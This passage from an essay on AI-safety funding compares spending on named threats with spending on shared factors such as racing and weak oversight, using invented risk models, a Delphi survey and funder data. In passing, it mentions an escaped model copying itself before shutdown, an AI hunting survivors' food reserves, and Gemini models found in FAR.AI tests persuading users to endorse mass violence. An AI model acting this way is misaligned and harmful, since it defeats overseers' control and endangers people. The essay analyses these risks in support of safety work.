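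This record probably makes the lists look better than they were. Some categories are so wide that they could hardly fail. "Abilities that emerge unexpectedly", for example, would cover almost any surprise. Researchers also tested for the dangers on the lists, so those are the dangers they found. As Kolt points out, we observe only the capabilities that we test for. Most importantly, none of the events in the table was a catastrophe. The lists did well at predicting early problems over three or four years, but nobody knows whether they include whatever might eventually kill millions of people.

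Kolt recommends that regulators respond to this uncertainty by trying many different strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, expanding the ones that work and continuing to experiment. A funder could follow that advice without deciding whether broad or targeted work is better in general.

### When small harms add up

A catastrophe might not come from any single scenario, but the argument from ignorance rests on the assumption that an unforeseen catastrophe would be a scenario missing from the list. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a forum essay, criticises the habit of treating AI, pandemics and nuclear war as nearly independent problems and then asking which is the biggest.

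*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive one, a very capable AI system abruptly takes over or destroys humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to prevent one threat at a time. Suppose a society has a strength of 100 units and can survive any shock smaller than its strength. If 20 disruptions each take away 5% of its remaining strength, it is left with 100 × 0.95^20, or about 36 units, so a shock of 50 destroys it. Preventing any one disruption would leave it with only 38 units, and it would take preventing seven of the 20 for it to survive. Reducing the damage from every disruption by a third would also be enough, leaving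 it with about 51 units.

Kasirzadeh's main example is a scenario set in 2035. Fake videos have made it nearly impossible to tell what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals break into household devices, and automated trading destabilises markets. People stop trusting institutions and one another. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.

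The shock at the end of that story is a named threat that was on all three early lists. Better defences for power grids would have prevented the collapse, at least until another shock came. So even an accumulative catastrophe may have a last step that targeted work can block.

The damage also might not keep accumulating. Kasirzadeh compares it with climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major one. Carbon dioxide builds up because nature removes it slowly, but people often respond to a fraud or a security breach by repairing the weakness, so society grows weaker only if the damage outpaces the repairs. Nobody can measure a society's ability to recover the way scientists measure carbon dioxide, and Kasirzadeh lists the search for early warning signs as an open question. The story also gives too little support for the step from blackouts to permanent collapse, since countries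 have recovered from wars that destroyed most of their large cities.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks strikes, lost revenue or an army that refuses to shoot.

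If AI can do all of that work more cheaply, the dependence disappears. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep voters content, much like some governments funded by oil. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to change course, and could then lose even the resources they need to live.

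This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and every owner had a sensible reason for asking.

One objection is that people would have excellent AI advisers, who could warn them in time. The warning might not help, though, if every company and country knew the danger but still couldn't risk slowing down alone. Another is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners, for example, vote, own property and have considerable influence. This objection is more serious, and the answer depends on whether votes and property rights would remain secure in a state that no longer needed most of its citizens. The example of pensioners can't settle that question, because they have always lived alongside millions of workers and soldiers whom the state needed.

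The theory is also hard to test. A fall in workers' share of national income would fit gradual disempowerment, but it would also fit ordinary automation that leaves people richer and still in charge. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence humans keep in the economy, culture and politics, which would at least show whether several kinds of influence were declining together. For now, gradual disempowerment is plausible, but there is little evidence for or against it.

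### Defence in depth

Another way to prepare for unknown threats is to identify the stages that any human extinction would have to go through. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three: something starts causing damage, the damage reaches a global scale, and the resulting catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention can stop the first stage, response the second and resilience the third.

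The probability of extinction is the product of the three. If there is a 20% chance that a disaster starts, a 10% chance that it then becomes global and a 5% chance that a global disaster kills everyone, the total is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

Halving any of the three halves the total, so a funder can choose whichever is cheapest to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They also discuss risk factors that weaken the layers.

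Applied to AI, each layer can include measures for a named threat and measures that work without one:

| Layer | For a named threat | For threats nobody has named |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Filters on questions about pathogens | Protected ways for employees to report any danger |
| Response | A stockpile of vaccine against a known virus | The ability to shut down any model quickly |
| Resilience | Stores of protective masks | Food reserves, and water systems that people can run by hand |

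Response and resilience need less foresight than prevention does, because they start from damage people can already see. A city without power needs water whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty AI system or a storm. But resilience helps only after a disaster has become global, when many people may already have died.

AI could also defeat these layers in ways that an asteroid couldn't. Food reserves would help survivors of an accident, but an AI system trying to kill people could look for the reserves. An escaped model might copy itself before anyone shut it down. In a gradual disempowerment, there might be no moment when the emergency plan obviously applied.

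### Which factor, and which unknown threats?

How strongly unforeseen threats favour broad work depends first on their share of the total risk, which a funder can only estimate. If nearly all of the risk comes from bioweapons, hacking and loss of control, the case for broad work depends on how much it reduces the risk from those three.

Even if unlisted threats account for a large share, work on a broad factor helps only if that factor affects them. Audits of five frontier developers could catch an unexpected fault in one of their models, like the one Betley and colleagues produced. They would do nothing about a danger from a small model that anyone can download, and little about gradual disempowerment, where every model might pass the audit. A slower race between developers would give people more time to notice all three, but only if someone was monitoring for new problems.

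Some targeted measures also work against threats that nobody has thought of. Good security, for example, stops thieves from taking a model, whatever they plan to do with it.

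## How should a funder compare the two kinds of work?

A funder choosing between a filter for questions about pathogens and a treaty to slow the AI race needs a shared measure. The most natural one is how many percentage points each grant would take off the total risk of an AI catastrophe.

### An invented example

Suppose that each threat *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe this century, and that the threats are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then:

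1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*)

The symbol Π means "multiply these together", so the formula works out the chance of escaping every threat and subtracts it from 1.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Threat | Probability | Share due to racing | Points due to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Cyberattack | 1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Unlisted threats | 3% | 30% | 0.9 |
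| Total | 10% | 31% | 3.1 |

The probabilities add up to 10%, and the formula gives 9.7%. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice.

Racing affects all four threats, so they aren't independent, but this hardly changes the total. Suppose the race is equally likely to turn fierce, which raises every risk by half, or to stay mild, which halves every risk. The total is then 9.6% instead of 9.7%, so a funder can simply add the risks.

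Suppose a funder is choosing between two grants. One pays for alignment research that cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth, a reduction of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points. The other removes a quarter of the risk due to racing, a reduction of 3.1 × 0.25, or about 0.78 points. About half of that reduction comes from loss of control and the rest from the other three threats.

### What would change the ranking

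With the two grants this close, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the order. In general, the grants save:

- Threat grant: *p × e × c × q*
- Racing grant: *F × r × q*

*p* is the probability of the threat, *e* is the fraction by which the work cuts it, and *c* is the share of that risk that comes from the developers the work reaches. *F* is the number of points due to racing, and *r* is the fraction of those points the work removes. In both lines, *q* is the chance that the work succeeds because of the grant. Both lines add this chance to the break-even rule from medicine. Dividing each result by the cost of the grant gives the points saved per dollar.

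| Assumption | Points saved by alignment research | Points saved by reducing racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both grants certain to succeed | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Research 50% likely to succeed, racing grant 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Research reaches developers with 60% of the risk | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| No unlisted threats | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Unlisted threats at 6% instead of 3% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The chance of success makes the biggest difference. A racing grant with a 10% chance of success is worth only 0.31 points even if success would end racing altogether, while research with a 50% chance is worth 0.40. To match the research, the original racing grant would need to cost about a fifth as much or have a 52% chance of success.

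The value of *q* also depends on what would happen without the grant. If another funder would have paid for the alignment research anyway, the grant adds almost nothing, however good the research is.

Both kinds of work achieve less when only some developers take part. If three developers carried equal risk and only one adopted the new alignment method, the research would save a third of 0.80 points, or 0.27. In Gan's model of three racing companies, one company slowing down alone achieved 27% of the reduction from a common rule, which here would be about 0.21 points. Researchers can at least publish their method, and the other two developers might then adopt it.

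The ranking reverses once the risk from unlisted threats exceeds about 3.3%, but only if racing accounts for 30% of that risk. If racing accounts for none of it, racing work saves 0.55 points however large the unlisted risk is. The ranking also reverses if racing's share of the loss-of-control risk is 43% instead of 40%, and nobody can estimate that share to within three points. A funder can therefore learn little from a small lead in a model like this. A fivefold difference in the odds of success is much more informative, and often easier to judge.

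The most doubtful assumption in the example is that harm is proportional to racing, so that removing a quarter of the race removes a quarter of the harm. A few extra months for safety tests might bring most of the benefit of a much longer delay, or almost none.

### Counting the same disaster twice

Someone could draw up a similar table for weak oversight, and a funder might then want to add the two factors together. That would be a mistake, because some disasters need both. Suppose the invented 10 points divide like this:

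| What the disaster requires | Points of risk |
|---|---|
| Racing but not weak oversight | 1.1 |
| Weak oversight but not racing | 1.5 |
| Both racing and weak oversight | 2.0 |
| Neither | 5.4 |

Ending racing would save 3.1 points, and fixing oversight would save 3.5. Doing both would save 4.6 points, not 6.6, because both figures include the same 2.0 points.

This is why, as Ord pointed out, the shares of different factors don't have to add up to 100%. Four factors that each accounted for 31% would add up to 124%.

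The double counting is small for modest grants. Reducing both factors by a quarter would save 1.53 points, while adding the separate savings gives 1.65. The double counting is much larger for a funder who plans to remove most of a factor, or who divides a whole budget according to the share of the risk attributed to each factor.

Threats and factors overlap in the same way. If alignment research has already cut the loss-of-control risk to 3.2%, racing has less risk to worsen, so the racing grant reduces risk by 0.70 points instead of 0.78. A funder can avoid these problems by estimating the total risk with and without its whole set of grants, instead of adding up a separate estimate for each.

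### What 272 experts thought

Real inputs for such a model would have to come from expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

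For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

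| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Racing therefore tied with two groups of threats as the most severe risk. But with pragmatic efforts, racing did not stay above 10%, while five other risks did: the other three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

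Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't show that racing is the easiest of the big problems to fix, even though its probability fell by more than half. Larger risks have more room to fall, and some efforts may already be under way. Having more room to fall doesn't explain the result for racing well, because racing started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by about the same number of points. A better reason for doubt is that they told the experts to assume that companies and governments would make an effort. For racing, getting rivals to do that is most of the problem. They didn't ask the experts how likely such efforts were, or which ones would work.

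The list also mixes threats with a factor that works through them. If a company rushes out a model that then helps someone make a weapon, the disaster could fall under all three of the top headings, so adding their probabilities gives a meaningless 59%. The study didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and a funder can't use its 16.6% for racing as the attributable fraction in the example above.

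The probabilities may be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and people who choose to study a danger are likely to worry about it. They were not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. They rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. When all the experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and racing didn't make the top five.

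The confidence intervals are also wide, at 12.0% to 21.6% for racing and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The study is reasonable evidence that racing is among the most serious AI risks, but it gives little help in deciding how to divide money between racing and the other risks.

### Where the money goes

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has roughly tripled in a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Their funding adds up to about $570 million for 2025, with a few figures missing, and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because some funders give through others.

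Many of the entries are guesses. An earlier edition, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), put this year's giving by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $350 million by doubling the total for the first six months. The November figure is $200 million.

No funder in the bulletin reports how much it spends on named threats and how much on shared factors. The last column here is therefore a rough judgement based on what each funder says it supports:

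| Funder | Amount in 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and growing the field | Over $1 billion | Mostly loss of control |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150 million by September | Pandemics, whether or not AI is involved |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million | Mostly named threats |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million | Mostly shared factors |
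| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Both |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Mostly shared factors |

More than half of the expected total comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation's commitments to technical safety, security and growing the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

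The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also leans towards named threats. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* described more than $130 million in forthcoming grants and four areas of work: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Some of this work also helps against threats beyond those named. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects against any airborne pathogen, whether engineered or natural.

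Astralis funds AI governance in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, including China. Jaan Tallinn, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two funders, favours speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. The fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards to the public and politicians.

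If only half of Coefficient's billion dollars counts as work on loss of control, the named threats in the table receive about $900 million, and shared factors receive at most $200 million. The gap is probably smaller, because Coefficient also makes AI policy grants, which it doesn't mention in its description of the billion. Named threats almost certainly still get most of the money.

Grants can be hard to assign to one kind of work. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.16 million. Of this, $700,000 pays for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, a specific threat. But the same money also strengthens a regulator, because the tests are for the European Union's AI Office, which lacked the capacity to run them.

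### Where the people work

Far more people work on keeping AI under control than on most other AI risks. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while only tens of people work on many of the other risks.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers, and less than 1% at one of them. The review leaves out most work on misuse and policy.

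Work on named threats is also unevenly staffed. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, which is close to ordinary product development, while between 10 and 50 work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, such as virology. So a funder looking for a neglected area can find one within work on named threats.

### Diminishing returns

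The first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth, because funders tend to pick the best projects first. Suppose each doubling of the $900 million for named threats would save 0.4 points, while each doubling of the $200 million for shared factors would save only 0.1. An extra $10 million would then save 0.0064 points if spent on named threats and 0.0070 if spent on shared factors. Shared factors do slightly better in this example because the field is so much smaller, even though each doubling there saves only a quarter as much.

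A field can also be small because money doesn't help much, so low spending alone is weak evidence that more would be useful. The case for more spending is stronger for lobbying, because the law partly explains why so little is spent on it. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts are allowed to do only a little lobbying, and most private foundations can't give much to groups that do more.

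The forum post *stop donating to ai safety research* argues on these grounds that individual donors should fund lobbying. It reports that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. The comparison is lopsided because it sets a whole industry against one group, and companies also lobby on issues unrelated to safety. The post also undercounted Coefficient's policy grants for 2025. It found three, and a reader named five more.

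Donors also lose a tax deduction by giving to a lobbying group. In the post's example, giving $1 million to a charity costs someone who earns $5 million about $659,000 after tax relief. For the same cost, they could give only $659,000 to lobbying, so each dollar of lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good to be the better choice. That isn't a very demanding requirement if the field is as neglected as the post suggests. Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas of AI safety work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, also found that policy advocacy and communication were neglected.

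Returns could diminish faster if much more money arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled what might happen if such fortunes and the OpenAI Foundation's stake became available to spend. In the main scenario, annual funding in 2028 is 31 times its 2025 level, but the field can use only 4.2 times the 2025 level, or $0.92 billion.

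That limit looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of its grants cover two or three years of spending, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The underlying worry is still reasonable, because Coefficient says staff time is now the main thing preventing it from doing more. If skilled people are scarcer than money, training them may be worth more than another research grant, and many of them could later work on either specific threats or broad risk factors.

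### How quickly a funder can learn

Fast feedback lets a funder get more successes for the same money by dropping failing projects early. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of working. A funder who learns the result only at the end spends an average of $50 million per success. If the first $1 million pays for a pilot that shows whether the project will work, the average falls to $14 million, which covers five pilots and the remaining $9 million for the one project that works.

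Work on named threats has the advantage that funders can see sooner whether it helped. Founders Pledge describes a test by the research group FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini models tried to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although they refused direct requests for such material. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. By contrast, a diplomat trying to slow the AI race may not know for a decade whether the effort helped.

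A quick result is useful only if it measures something important. Alignment researchers have seen models improve on one test and still misbehave in other situations. Some work on broad risk factors also produces early results. For example, engineers can test monitoring equipment long before any treaty exists by hiding a computing job in a data centre and seeing whether the equipment finds it.

Delay also matters if the danger is close, because some of the risk may fall before a project takes effect. Suppose half of the risk in the invented example falls before an agreement on racing could take effect. The racing grant could then reduce the risk by at most 0.39 points instead of 0.78. The same delay would reduce the value of research just as much, so a funder has to estimate the delay for each project. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years,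 while its other teams spread their work across different possible dates.

### Who is placed to act

The best choice also depends on who is choosing. The experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility for nearly all the risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and much less to the public. But Saeri and colleagues asked about overall responsibility, without separating who ought to act from who could make the most difference.

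A developer can put safeguards on its own models immediately, without anyone else's agreement. It has much less power over the race between developers, but it can strengthen oversight by giving outside inspectors proper access.

Governments can bind every developer in their territory, so they are best placed to lead on common rules and international agreements. They also have some targeted powers that nobody else has, such as requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders.

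Philanthropists can fund work that companies have little reason to fund and governments are slow to start, including independent tests and methods for verifying a treaty. But much of the new money may come from people and institutions that own part of an AI company, and a slower race could make them poorer. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is in an awkward position to fund work that might slow OpenAI. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action show that an AI company will sometimes pay for advocacy of stricter rules, but its owners would probably prefer rules that suit its products.

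Some funders try to avoid this conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. According to Manifund, Coefficient normally donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Funders like these are better placed than most to work on racing and oversight.

An individual researcher mostly has their own time to give. Joining a field of 20 people increases its workforce by 5%, while joining one of 1,000 increases it by 0.1%, which favours neglected areas. But skills don't transfer as easily as money. A virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work may be one of very few people able to do that job. The same virologist would have to start almost from scratch on treaty verification.
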